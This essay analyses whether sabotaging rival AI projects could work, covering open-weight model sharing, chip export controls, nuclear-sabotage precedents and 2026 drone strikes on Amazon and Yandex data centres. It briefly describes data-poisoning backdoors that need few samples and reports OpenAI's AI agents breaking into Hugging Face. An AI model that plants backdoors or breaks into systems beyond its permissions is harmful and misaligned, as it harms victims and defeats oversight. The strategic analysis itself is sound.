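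A state that wanted to cheat could still train a military system in a civilian data centre and leave out the watermark. The rules would make this riskier, because inspectors could treat any unmarked military system as a violation, but they would have to find it first. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel could work only if cheating brought no large or lasting advantage and the first state to reach AGI did not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its adversaries. These conditions are reasonable on Mazarr's view of AI, but they exclude the situation that MAIM's proponents fear most. The cartel would address MIRI's concern even less, because a company could build a superintelligence for civilian use without breaking any of the cartel's rules.

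## The case for sharing AI openly, and what it does to the case for attack

A state can also make its rivals less afraid by giving its technology away. If anyone can download a model, rivals don't need to attack a data centre to break a monopoly on it. Supporters think sharing benefits the country that does it, while critics think it helps criminals and enemies and wastes that country's lead. Either way, sharing limits what sabotage can achieve, because an attacker cannot destroy copies already on thousands of computers.

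Researchers can share their methods by publishing papers, and developers can release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Most Chinese developers release open-weight models but withhold their training data and training code, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. Outsiders can therefore run and adapt these models but could not rebuild them from scratch.

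### Openness as a national strategy

Open publication lets a country's developers build on each other's work instead of repeating it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Chinese companies releasing capable models every few months, each drawing on earlier ones. According to ChinaTalk, openness has cost these companies revenue but won them trust and users abroad. The strategy suits a country slightly behind the frontier better than it suits the leader, because the leader has more to give away and less to learn from other countries' work.

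Openness can also attract foreign users who come to depend on a country's tools. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a congressional report, which also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much to use. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but its records also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines.

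Some governments have helped pay for AI models built on Chinese ones. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the Japanese state, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. These governments have a reason not to sabotage Chinese developers, because that would delay their own next upgrade. Their dependence is limited, however, because Beijing can only withhold later versions, not switch off the copies Rakuten already has.

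Outsiders can also examine an open model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. It judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. American officials did not have to spy on a leading Chinese developer to get a detailed estimate of what it could do.

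### Does seeing a rival's progress calm fear or feed it?

In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she thinks ambiguity is the main danger. States often cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for attack or defence, so they assume the worst and build up their own, which frightens the rival. Strategists call this the security dilemma. AI makes it worse because progress is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters, whereas missiles can be counted. A government that cannot tell how far behind it is may decide to strike early.

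Kreps wants governments and developers to make progress visible by publishing test results, model disclosures and the amount of computing power they use. She says this "does not mean public open-sourcing", but she welcomes the support for open models in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, because such models give everyone a common baseline that outsiders can check.

An open release shows only the minimum its developer can do, since the company may have a much better model that it has not released. Epoch AI, a US research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. A suspicious government could therefore study every published Chinese or American model and still fear a hidden one. Open weights would remove that fear only if developers published their best models promptly and rivals had some way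 of knowing that they did.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious about openness. *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (Bostrom, 2017) finds that its short-term effects look mostly beneficial but its long-term effects depend on what people share. Openness about safety measures and a project's goals seems good for present and future generations. Sharing source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race just as advanced AI arrives. If the leaders are only weeks apart, a developer that pauses for a safety check may lose the race, so safety methods that cause delay become harder to use.

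Kreps worries about a government that cannot see what its rival is doing and imagines the worst. Bostrom's argument applies to a government that can see its rival clearly and knows it could still win by cutting corners. Publishing test results would reassure the government Kreps describes, but it might encourage the one Bostrom describes to take that risk. Publishing methods would also narrow the gap between competitors, which is a reason to prefer Kreps's limited kind of transparency if the aim is to prevent a reckless race.

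Kreps recognises that a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not do the same. She suggests that rivals disclose in small steps that each can verify.

### Misuse, military use and a shorter lead

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a user. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that control, and nobody can stop users from removing the model's safeguards. CAISI found that even GLM-5.2's original safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

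Some of this harm has already happened. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

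Defenders can use open models too. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saying that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital, unlike a criminal gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. This objection is stronger for hacking tools than for most other uses of AI, because attacks often hurt the slowest defenders.

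Anyone can download an openly released model, including a rival's armed forces, who can run it on a secret network where its developer can't see what they ask. In 2024 researchers linked to China's army described a military intelligence tool they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The model they used was fairly weak, so the tool is better evidence of intent than of danger, but a stronger release would be just as easy to adapt.

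Openness also shortens the leader's advantage. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open model was four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

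For supporters of MAIM, sharing AI openly, like theft, reduces the danger of only one side having a system, but it also lets more people run a system that might be uncontrollable. Rivals worried about such a system would have no single project to stop.

### What Washington and Beijing are doing

American policy encourages American open models and tries to discourage Chinese ones. In August 2026 the White House presented a plan for voluntary testing of advanced models before release, but the plan exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Citing unnamed sources, Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the plan covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that officials might add open models if these became much more capable. The exemption makes commercial sense,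 but testing before release is more useful for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot withdraw an open model once it is released.

In November 2026 Republicans on two House committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open models. Uren thinks their best recommendation is that the United States should build up its own open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain to do this. Leading companies would get protection from antitrust law so they could cooperate on security, including on preventing others from copying their models. In return they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

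Officials have also discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. When a Chinese model is released openly, officials can inspect it and no longer have to wonder what it can do, but they worry instead that American companies will come to rely on it.

China's policy is also mixed. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing but also demanded security and controllability, as Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Some observers took the call for openness as settling the matter. Nine days before the speech, however, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that officials were discussing export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

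Those limits appeared in draft on 16 October. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, and its science ministry proposed requiring a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ basic calculations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, another name for weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

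Chinese export controls would exempt technology that is already public, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Open-sourcing might also qualify for an automatic licence. Foreigners could use a restricted model over the internet, but running it on servers abroad would require a licence.

The draft does not make clear how freely a developer could publish a new frontier model for the first time. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to rush out their largest models before the rules become final. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply, but is not doing so.

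### Why sabotage cannot take back a published model

Sharing AI models openly and denying them to rivals work against each other. Once a state publishes a model, it can no longer keep that model from a rival, even by attacking the rival later. The rival can also fall back on published models if sabotage damages its own work.

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones helps show how much this matters. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, open models trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many tests. To measure the lag in months, Epoch took the best open model on each day and found the last date on which the world's best model had not been clearly better.

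Suppose a rival's model matches the best in the world until sabotage sets it back six months. If the rival can download a model that is only four months behind the best, it will use that instead. The gap in capability will then stay near four months, and the attacker will lose a third of the benefit it expected.

The loss is greater if the rival was already behind. Suppose the rival trailed by *b* months before the attack, the attack sets it back *s* months, and open models trail the frontier by *o* months. After the attack, the rival will be behind by *b* + *s* or *o* months, whichever is smaller. The table shows how much a six-month setback would add to the attacker's lead with no open models, and with open models at two distances from the frontier.

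| Rival's own lag before the attack | Months added with no open models | Added if open models trail by four months | Added if they trail by six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Two months | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Four months | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Six months | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The six-month column is there because Epoch's result depends on how it defines catching up. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the older model is better with at least 95 per cent confidence. When it instead requires the open model to score higher, the average lag grows to six months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the lag is almost twice what public tests show. Developers may tune open models more heavily to public tests, so these models do worse on private ones.

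Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber abilities, which particularly worry governments. By that estimate, a rival that was level with the leader before a six-month setback would gain little or nothing by downloading an open model. So open models clearly weaken the case for sabotaging a rival that is already behind, but weaken the case for sabotaging an equal much less.

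### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that someone other than the victim will keep publishing good models. In 2026 most of the best open models were Chinese. If the United States sabotaged one Chinese company, that company could use another Chinese company's model, but sabotaging all the leading Chinese companies would delay the open models too, and the four-month limit would no longer apply. American companies could use Chinese models after an attack by China, but China would have only a weaker American model to use after an American attack. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 on Epoch's index in August 2025, when the company's closed GPT-5 scored 150.

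Regular American releases of open models would close some of that gap. The Manhattan Institute wants them in order to compete with China, but they would also give Chinese developers a better fallback if the United States sabotaged their work. A government considering both policies should take into account that open releases make sabotage less valuable.

A downloaded model, like a stolen one, is also of little use without the computing power to run it. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects other states to stay close behind the United States and to be limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI systems. A state whose training run was spoiled can download a model and run it on the chips it still has, but one that has lost a large data centre might be able to run far fewer copies of the same model. The availability of open models therefore weakens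 the case for quietly spoiling a training run more than the case for destroying hardware, which is more dangerous.

Weights also don't include the unpublished methods behind them, which a rival may need to train its next model. The rival's own researchers would make up for some of what is missing. Bostrom says firms do open research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill needed to understand and use discoveries made elsewhere. The rival's researchers would still have that skill after an attack spoiled a training run.

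Companies may also stop releasing their models openly. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model in 2026 without publishing the weights. Sabotage could lead other companies to do the same, because fear of attack would give them reason to be more secretive. The attacker might then gain more from its next operation, but it would lose the openness that had let it see what its rivals could do.

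Finally, a four-month lag would matter much more during an intelligence recursion, when it could amount to years of progress at today's pace. Someone who expects a recursion can therefore accept Epoch's figure and still think the leader could gain a decisive advantage before anyone else could download a comparable model.

### Chip controls and limits on copying

Chip export controls and limits on distillation lie between sharing and sabotage, since they deny a rival technology without damaging anything it has.

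A state can publish a model and still limit how much its rival gets out of it by controlling chips. Anyone can copy the weights almost for free, but running them takes chips, and two countries cannot use the same chip at once. Chip controls work less well for small models, which can run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that such models matched the frontier's performance within a year.

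Chinese developers appear to be short of computing power. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by October 2026 appeared to have used 10²⁶ calculations in training, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, released by the American company xAI in July 2025, is 25 times the Chinese maximum, though Epoch calls the estimate speculative. Export controls are a likely cause of the difference, but these figures don't show how much of it is due to them rather than to differences in money or business strategy.

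The shortage has had a much smaller effect on measured ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about one eleventh of the computing that went into GPT-5, by Epoch's estimate. It scored 148 on Epoch's index, two points below GPT-5, which was then less than six months old. Better algorithms probably explain some of this, and distillation may too. Chip controls may have their greatest effect on how many customers or soldiers a country can serve at once, which test scores do not measure.

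Smugglers have taken Nvidia's AI chips to China despite American export controls, and Reuters mentions cases that went unpunished. Homeland Security News Wire argues that releasing open weights has worked well for China under American restrictions because its models can go abroad without an export licence. If so, the controls may have strengthened the Chinese strategy that members of Congress now want to counter.

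Much less is known about limits on distillation. The campaigns that Anthropic described continued into the summer of 2026 despite its bans. In July, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen American technology in this way. By November it had not punished any, according to Reuters, so nobody could measure the effect of sanctions. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much blocking accounts slows imitators. Limits on distillation are also useless for a model whose weights are public.

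### Does Beijing see these restrictions as hostile?

China's government objects to American export controls. In October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, after Washington added Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. China has also retaliated for similar listings. In June 2026 MOFCOM (2026) said that China had restricted exports to ten American organisations and taken measures against 46 American companies in government purchasing, in response to a US list of alleged Chinese military companies.

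These responses were commercial, which suggests that Beijing treats the restrictions as hostile economic acts rather than as attacks. The two governments also bargain over the restrictions. In November 2025, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its blacklists to companies' affiliates (GMT8 Press, *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters*, 2025). A government could not bargain over past sabotage in this way, because it cannot undo a ruined training run.

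China's own draft export controls weaken its complaint. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, defends them as necessary for national security, which is also Washington's justification. The draft uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as a 2023 American executive order. Because both governments restrict exports, they will find it hard to call the practice an act of war.

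That could change if the restrictions became much tighter. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, when an American oil embargo contributed to the desperation behind Japan's decision to fight. Chinese developers are short of chips but still competitive, so their position is nothing like Japan's. A government that wanted to avoid causing such desperation would leave China some prospect of buying or making enough chips for ordinary uses.

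### What a state could share

In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) thought people were right to fear one group controlling AGI and choosing its values. She asked which parts of AI development should be open and which closed. That question is more useful than asking whether AI should be open, because the things a state might share have very different effects.

| What the state shares | Benefit to the sharer | Help to a rival | Effect on fear |
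|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Makes accidents less likely, including in foreign projects | Usually small, though better control can also make a model more useful | Lowers fear of accidents, but hardly affects fear of domination |
| Training methods | Outside researchers test and improve them | Large and lasting, if the rival has enough chips | Makes a secret breakthrough less likely, but tightens the race |
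| Model weights | Wins users, influence and outside scrutiny | Immediate, and impossible to withdraw | Shows what the owner has released, but not what it has kept |
| Chips | Brings in revenue and keeps buyers reliant on the seller | Large for both training and running models, though the seller can stop future sales | Reassures the buyer, but may alarm people in the seller's own country |

Safety research is the easiest kind of AI research to justify sharing, as Bostrom also concludes. Even a government that wanted to stay ahead would gain if its rivals made fewer dangerous mistakes. Some safety work reveals how models fail, so developers should fix serious weaknesses before describing them publicly.

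Methods are probably the most damaging thing for a leader in AI to give away, because they help a rival for longer than weights do. Sharing weights does less damage to the leader if the developer waits until better models exist. A government unsure about selling chips can start with a few and stop if it regrets the decision. Published weights can't be recalled, so developers should test a model for dangerous abilities before they publish it.

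## Would sabotage stop a rival or only delay it?

A rival that can download a good open model recovers some of the progress it loses to sabotage. How much it would lose is a separate question that matters for MAIM, whose supporters think AI projects are easier to disrupt than to protect. A state can disrupt a project without preventing its completion. If the rival would still finish six months later, a threat to deny it superintelligence loses much of its force.

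No attack on a frontier training run is publicly known, so the evidence comes mostly from attacks on nuclear programmes and from two wars in 2026 in which drones hit commercial data centres.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

The Stuxnet worm damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. In 2010 David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. MIRI estimates that the worm damaged 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit.

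Iran recovered from the Stuxnet cyberattack within about a year. International inspectors counted about 3,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in November 2009 and about 4,800 a year later. Obama administration officials reportedly thought the sabotage had delayed Iran by eighteen months to two years, whereas the analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich had grown during the attack. Both could be right, since that capacity might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but nobody can observe how fast it would have grown.

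Iran later gave up far more centrifuges by agreement than it had lost to the worm. It had about 19,000 by 2015, and that year's nuclear deal reduced the number to about 6,100. Sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, although sanctions were probably more important. The deal did not last either. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits a year later.

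In 1981 Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. In her 2011 article *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the raid. The attack gained Israel time, but it also strengthened Iraq's resolve, and Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium instead of relying on a reactor. Enrichment was slower and harder, and Iraq managed the work badly, yet ten years later it was close to being able to build a weapon. It never did, because it lost the 1991 Gulf War, which began over Kuwait, and inspectors then dismantled the programme.

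Supporters of sabotage can point to Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor, which Syria never rebuilt. But Syria had only one such reactor and had relied on North Korean help to build it. The United States and China each have many data centres and thousands of engineers who know how to train models.

The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 were much heavier than Stuxnet. Israel bombed for twelve days and killed several leading nuclear scientists, and the United States struck the three main sites, using its largest conventional bombs on two of them. American military intelligence estimated the delay at a few months in a leaked early assessment, but the Pentagon soon said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching again within months and pointed out that bombs cannot remove knowledge. His inspectors lost track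 of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attacks had set the programme back by an uncertain amount and made it harder to monitor, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026.

AI developers would probably replace lost equipment faster than Iraq's or Iran's nuclear programs could, because they buy most of it from commercial suppliers. But each lost month would hurt AI developers more, because AI changes much faster than nuclear technology.

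### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security scholar, argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers who want to cause harm secretly must trade off speed, intensity and control, so improving one tends to worsen the others. These hackers depend on flaws in systems that someone else designed and runs. Finding the flaws takes time, and causing more damage makes discovery or an accident more likely.

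Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, after long preparation, hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers, but it returned within about six hours. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in 2017, was much more destructive. It spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. Stuxnet took years to prepare and was mild enough to stay hidden for a while, but it still spread to computers outside Iran.

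A saboteur attacking a training run would face the same difficulties. The run lasts only weeks or months, so he needs access before it starts or soon after. Crude damage would show up quickly in the developer's measurements, while damage subtle enough to escape them might not make the model much worse. If the developer published the spoiled model, people in the saboteur's own country could also end up using it.

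Poisoning the training data seems to take less effort than most other methods. According to Help Net Security, the Maryland and Sandia researchers cite evidence that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples however large the training set is. But these experiments usually teach a model to misbehave in response to a particular trigger. Such a flaw could make the model unsafe to rely on without making it less capable or delaying its successor.

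Maschmeyer wrote before AI systems could find and exploit software flaws largely by themselves. Attackers who use such systems may need less time to prepare, which would ease the trade-off, though defenders can use the same systems to find the flaws first.

### Gladstone AI's claim of a $20,000 attack

In a 2025 report from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, Edouard and Jeremie Harris wrote that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. They had spent a year on the research and visited a large American company's data centre with former special forces soldiers. They also said that someone had attacked one component at another company's site, and that the whole site would have closed for months if the attack had worked.

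Outsiders can't check most of this. The version TIME saw leaves out the method, which is responsible but means nobody else can judge the price or the odds of success. The Harrises do not identify the component. The attack they describe failed, so it is evidence only of an attempt. Greg Allen, an independent specialist TIME consulted, agreed that Chinese attackers outmatch American AI companies' defences, but his example was the theft of secrets from the chip designer Nvidia rather than sabotage.

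The Harrises say repairs would be slow because many critical parts come mostly or only from China and some have waiting lists of several years. China could lengthen an outage after an attack by delaying deliveries and blaming an ordinary shortage. Repairs after the 2026 drone strikes took many months in some places, so an outage of six months to a year is believable for a badly damaged site. But a developer that lost one data centre for a year would lose a year of work only if it had nowhere else to do it.

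### Iranian drones and Amazon's Gulf data centres

Iran struck Amazon's cloud-computing sites in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on its territory. Drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware could not establish at the time whether Iran had deliberately targeted Amazon (*Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*, 2026). Iran later named several American technology companies as possible targets.

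Few computers seem to have been damaged at first. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* reports figures from an internal Amazon document on the Emirati sites that Business Insider obtained: in the worst-hit building, 14 racks of servers were down and the strike had affected five more. But the cooling had failed and water had got in, so Amazon had to repair the building as well as the racks. Further attacks kept interrupting the work. At the end of April, Amazon still expected the repairs to take several more months.

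Amazon had planned for failures but not for a war. It divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the next. The zones are typically within about 100 kilometres of each other, a short distance for a drone. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline.

On 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Amazon was still working on the other two Emirati zones, but gave no date for finishing, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

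Most customers fared much better than the buildings. In March, Amazon advised them to move their work to other regions, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Careem, best known for its ride-hailing app, moved overnight and announced the next day that all its services were back.

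The attacks did not stop the Gulf's AI construction boom. In October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that work on more than $100 billion of large projects had generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs. The Emirati government was considering splitting up a planned five-gigawatt AI campus and putting some of it underground. But OpenAI, which was supposed to take a fifth of the campus, had not signed a lease by September. If fear of attack is part of the reason, Iran may have delayed more computing by discouraging investment than by damaging servers.

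### Ukrainian drones and Yandex

Yandex is Russia's largest technology company and one of its main AI developers. Ukrainian drones hit its data centre at Sasovo on 8 October 2026, another in Kaluga the next day and a third in Vladimir on 11 October. The attacks closed the Sasovo and Vladimir centres and disabled several modules at Kaluga. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strikes, but he said Ukraine was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

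According to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*, Yandex had blurred some of these sites on its own online maps. If that was a security measure, it didn't prevent the attacks.

Yandex lost about 115 megawatts of capacity in Russia, which was already short of data centres. That is less than a sixth of the estimated power demand of Amazon and Anthropic's site in Indiana. The outages still disrupted taxis, food deliveries, maps, email and banking across the country. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reported that the company withdrew its financial forecast for the year.

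Recovery was quick where Yandex could move work elsewhere. On 23 October, fifteen days after the first strike, it opened a replacement site, and by then it had restored access to 90.47 per cent of its cloud customers' data, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026). Yandex said in its results, covered in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026), that the key functions of all its services were working again by 29 October.

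By 10 November Yandex had restored 97.16 per cent of the cloud data and said the other 2.84 per cent was permanently lost (Meduza, *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). Customers who had switched on automatic backups lost nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). In December the company said it had recovered 99.99 per cent of access to files on Disk, its storage service (Vedomosti, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы*, 2026).

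Buildings and equipment take much longer to replace. *Атаки дронов на дата-центры России усугубили дефицит мощностей* (2026) cites estimates from the Russian newspaper Kommersant that replacing power and cooling equipment would take two to six months, and a new building about a year and a half. Replacing a supercomputer under sanctions could take two years.

The effect on Yandex's AI work is unclear. The company trains its models on three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir, which make up 73 per cent of Russia's supercomputing power, according to Kommersant's source. Soon after the strikes, the Russian outlet T-invariant claimed that all three were out of action. UA.News' *Украинские удары отбросили развитие ИИ в России на годы назад* (2026) relays T-invariant's explanation that the cooling system drew in outside air and filled the servers with soot. Cleaning them might take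 six months.

On 26 October Yandex said the supercomputers were undamaged and it was moving them to new sites (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026)). Yandex is better placed to know than T-invariant, but it also has investors to reassure, and no independent inspection appears to have settled the matter. Even by Yandex's account, the machines were out of use for weeks, and it gave no date for restarting them.

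On the day of the first strike, Yandex did not know whether it could restore the equipment at its Sasovo data centre, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). An attacker would find it even harder to tell how much it had achieved, so a government that had bombed a rival's AI project might have to decide whether to strike again without knowing if the first attack had worked.

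### Why these strikes do not test an attack on a frontier project

The Amazon sites ran ordinary cloud services, and nobody has reported that a frontier model was training there. Yandex trains AI models, but they are far behind the frontier. Its three supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) reports that the best of them fell from 19th in the world ranking in November 2021 to 101st in June 2026.

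Estimates of Russia's overall lag differ widely. Sberbank, Yandex's main domestic competitor, puts Russian developers six to nine months behind the Americans and Chinese. Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of as much as three to five years. Martin expected the strikes to set Russia back further, because it cannot easily replace its chips, but to have very little effect on the global AI race. He wrote before Yandex announced that its chips had survived.

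Both attackers were also fighting open wars, so they had no need to hide. Neither was trying to keep a country from reaching a particular level of AI. No one can convert the published measures of damage, such as outages and lost customer data, into months of AI progress. Developers who keep copies of their weights, code and training data in several places should lose very little information if a building burns, and would mainly lose the use of their chips. But extra copies give thieves more places to look, so protecting against sabotage can make theft easier.

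The strikes are better evidence of how long repairs take. Work that could be moved elsewhere recovered in days or weeks, but damaged buildings stayed closed for months, and repeated attacks slowed repairs. An attacker that could keep striking would delay its rival much longer than one that struck once, but it would have to fight a nearly continuous war.

### Going back to a clean copy

A developer can limit the harm from a sabotaged training run by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a saboteur corrupts a 90-day run on day 40 and the developer notices on day 60. If a clean checkpoint from day 40 survives, the developer repeats 20 days of training. It also loses the time it takes to find out what went wrong and when. MIRI expects developers to notice many attacks before a run ends, because they track a model's performance closely as it trains.

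The table assumes that the search takes ten days, during which no training takes place.

| What happens | Training to repeat | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices on day 60 and has a clean copy from day 40 | 20 days | 30 days |
| The developer notices on day 90 and has a clean copy from day 40 | 50 days | 60 days |
| The developer notices on day 60 but has no clean copy | 60 days | 70 days |
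| The developer never notices | None | None, but the model is worse |

A saboteur can make recovery harder by corrupting the data before training begins, because every checkpoint will then contain the fault. The developer may also restart too soon, before closing off the attacker's way in. But a company that trains several models at once can keep training the others while it investigates.

The delays from repeated attacks would add up. If every 90-day run took 120 days, the developer would work at three quarters of its normal speed and would be about six months behind after two years. To keep causing these delays, the saboteur would need a new way in whenever the developer closed the old one. MIRI has seen something similar in strategy games in which people play the American and Chinese governments during an AI race. The two sides often slowed each other down through sabotage, but neither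 stopped the other's AI development. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results depend on the organisers' assumptions about how sabotage works.

### Spreading a project over several sites

A developer can also protect itself by using more than one data centre. Suppose each site has a 40 per cent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. A project that relies on a single site has the same 40 per cent chance of surviving, but a project that has ten sites and needs any three of them has about an 83 per cent chance.

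The calculation assumes that one site's fate tells us nothing about another's, that all ten sites are equally useful, that the survivors can take over immediately and that the attacker strikes only once. It also gives the project more than three times the capacity it needs. With less to spare, spreading out can leave it worse off than staying in one place:

| Sites the project needs, out of ten | Chance that enough survive |
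|---|---|
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 8 | 1% |

A developer can train a single large model across several sites, as Google said in 2023 it had done with its largest Gemini model. But the sites have to exchange a lot of data quickly, and a developer in a race will want to use all its chips instead of keeping most of them in reserve. After an attack, it could still move chips from customers to its researchers. That would lose money, but a government that considered AI vital to its survival might cover the loss or insist on the move.

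The least realistic assumption is that each site survives or fails independently. Sites that run the same software share its flaws, so one cyberattack might disable them all. If there were a 20 per cent chance of such a shared failure, the project that needs three sites out of ten would survive about 67 per cent of the time instead of 83. Missiles and drones are less able to disable every site at once, because each has to reach its own target, but a war can still close neighbouring sites together, as happened in Bahrain. Dispersal can also raise each site's chance of survival if it forces the attacker to divide a limited force among ten targets.

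### Replacing the chips

Destroying chips causes a longer delay than spoiling a training run, but a growing industry can replace them quickly. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and an attack destroys half of it. If new chips keep arriving as planned, and the country has somewhere to put them, it will regain its old stock in about seven months. If the attack destroys 90 per cent, recovery will take about eleven months. Two years after either attack, the country will be only two to four months behind its original plan.

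This example understates the harm to the defender. The country loses a great deal of research while it has few chips, and investors may hesitate to build more data centers that could also be attacked. New chips may not arrive as planned either. Sanctions make Yandex's chips very hard to replace, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz slowed some construction in the Gulf.

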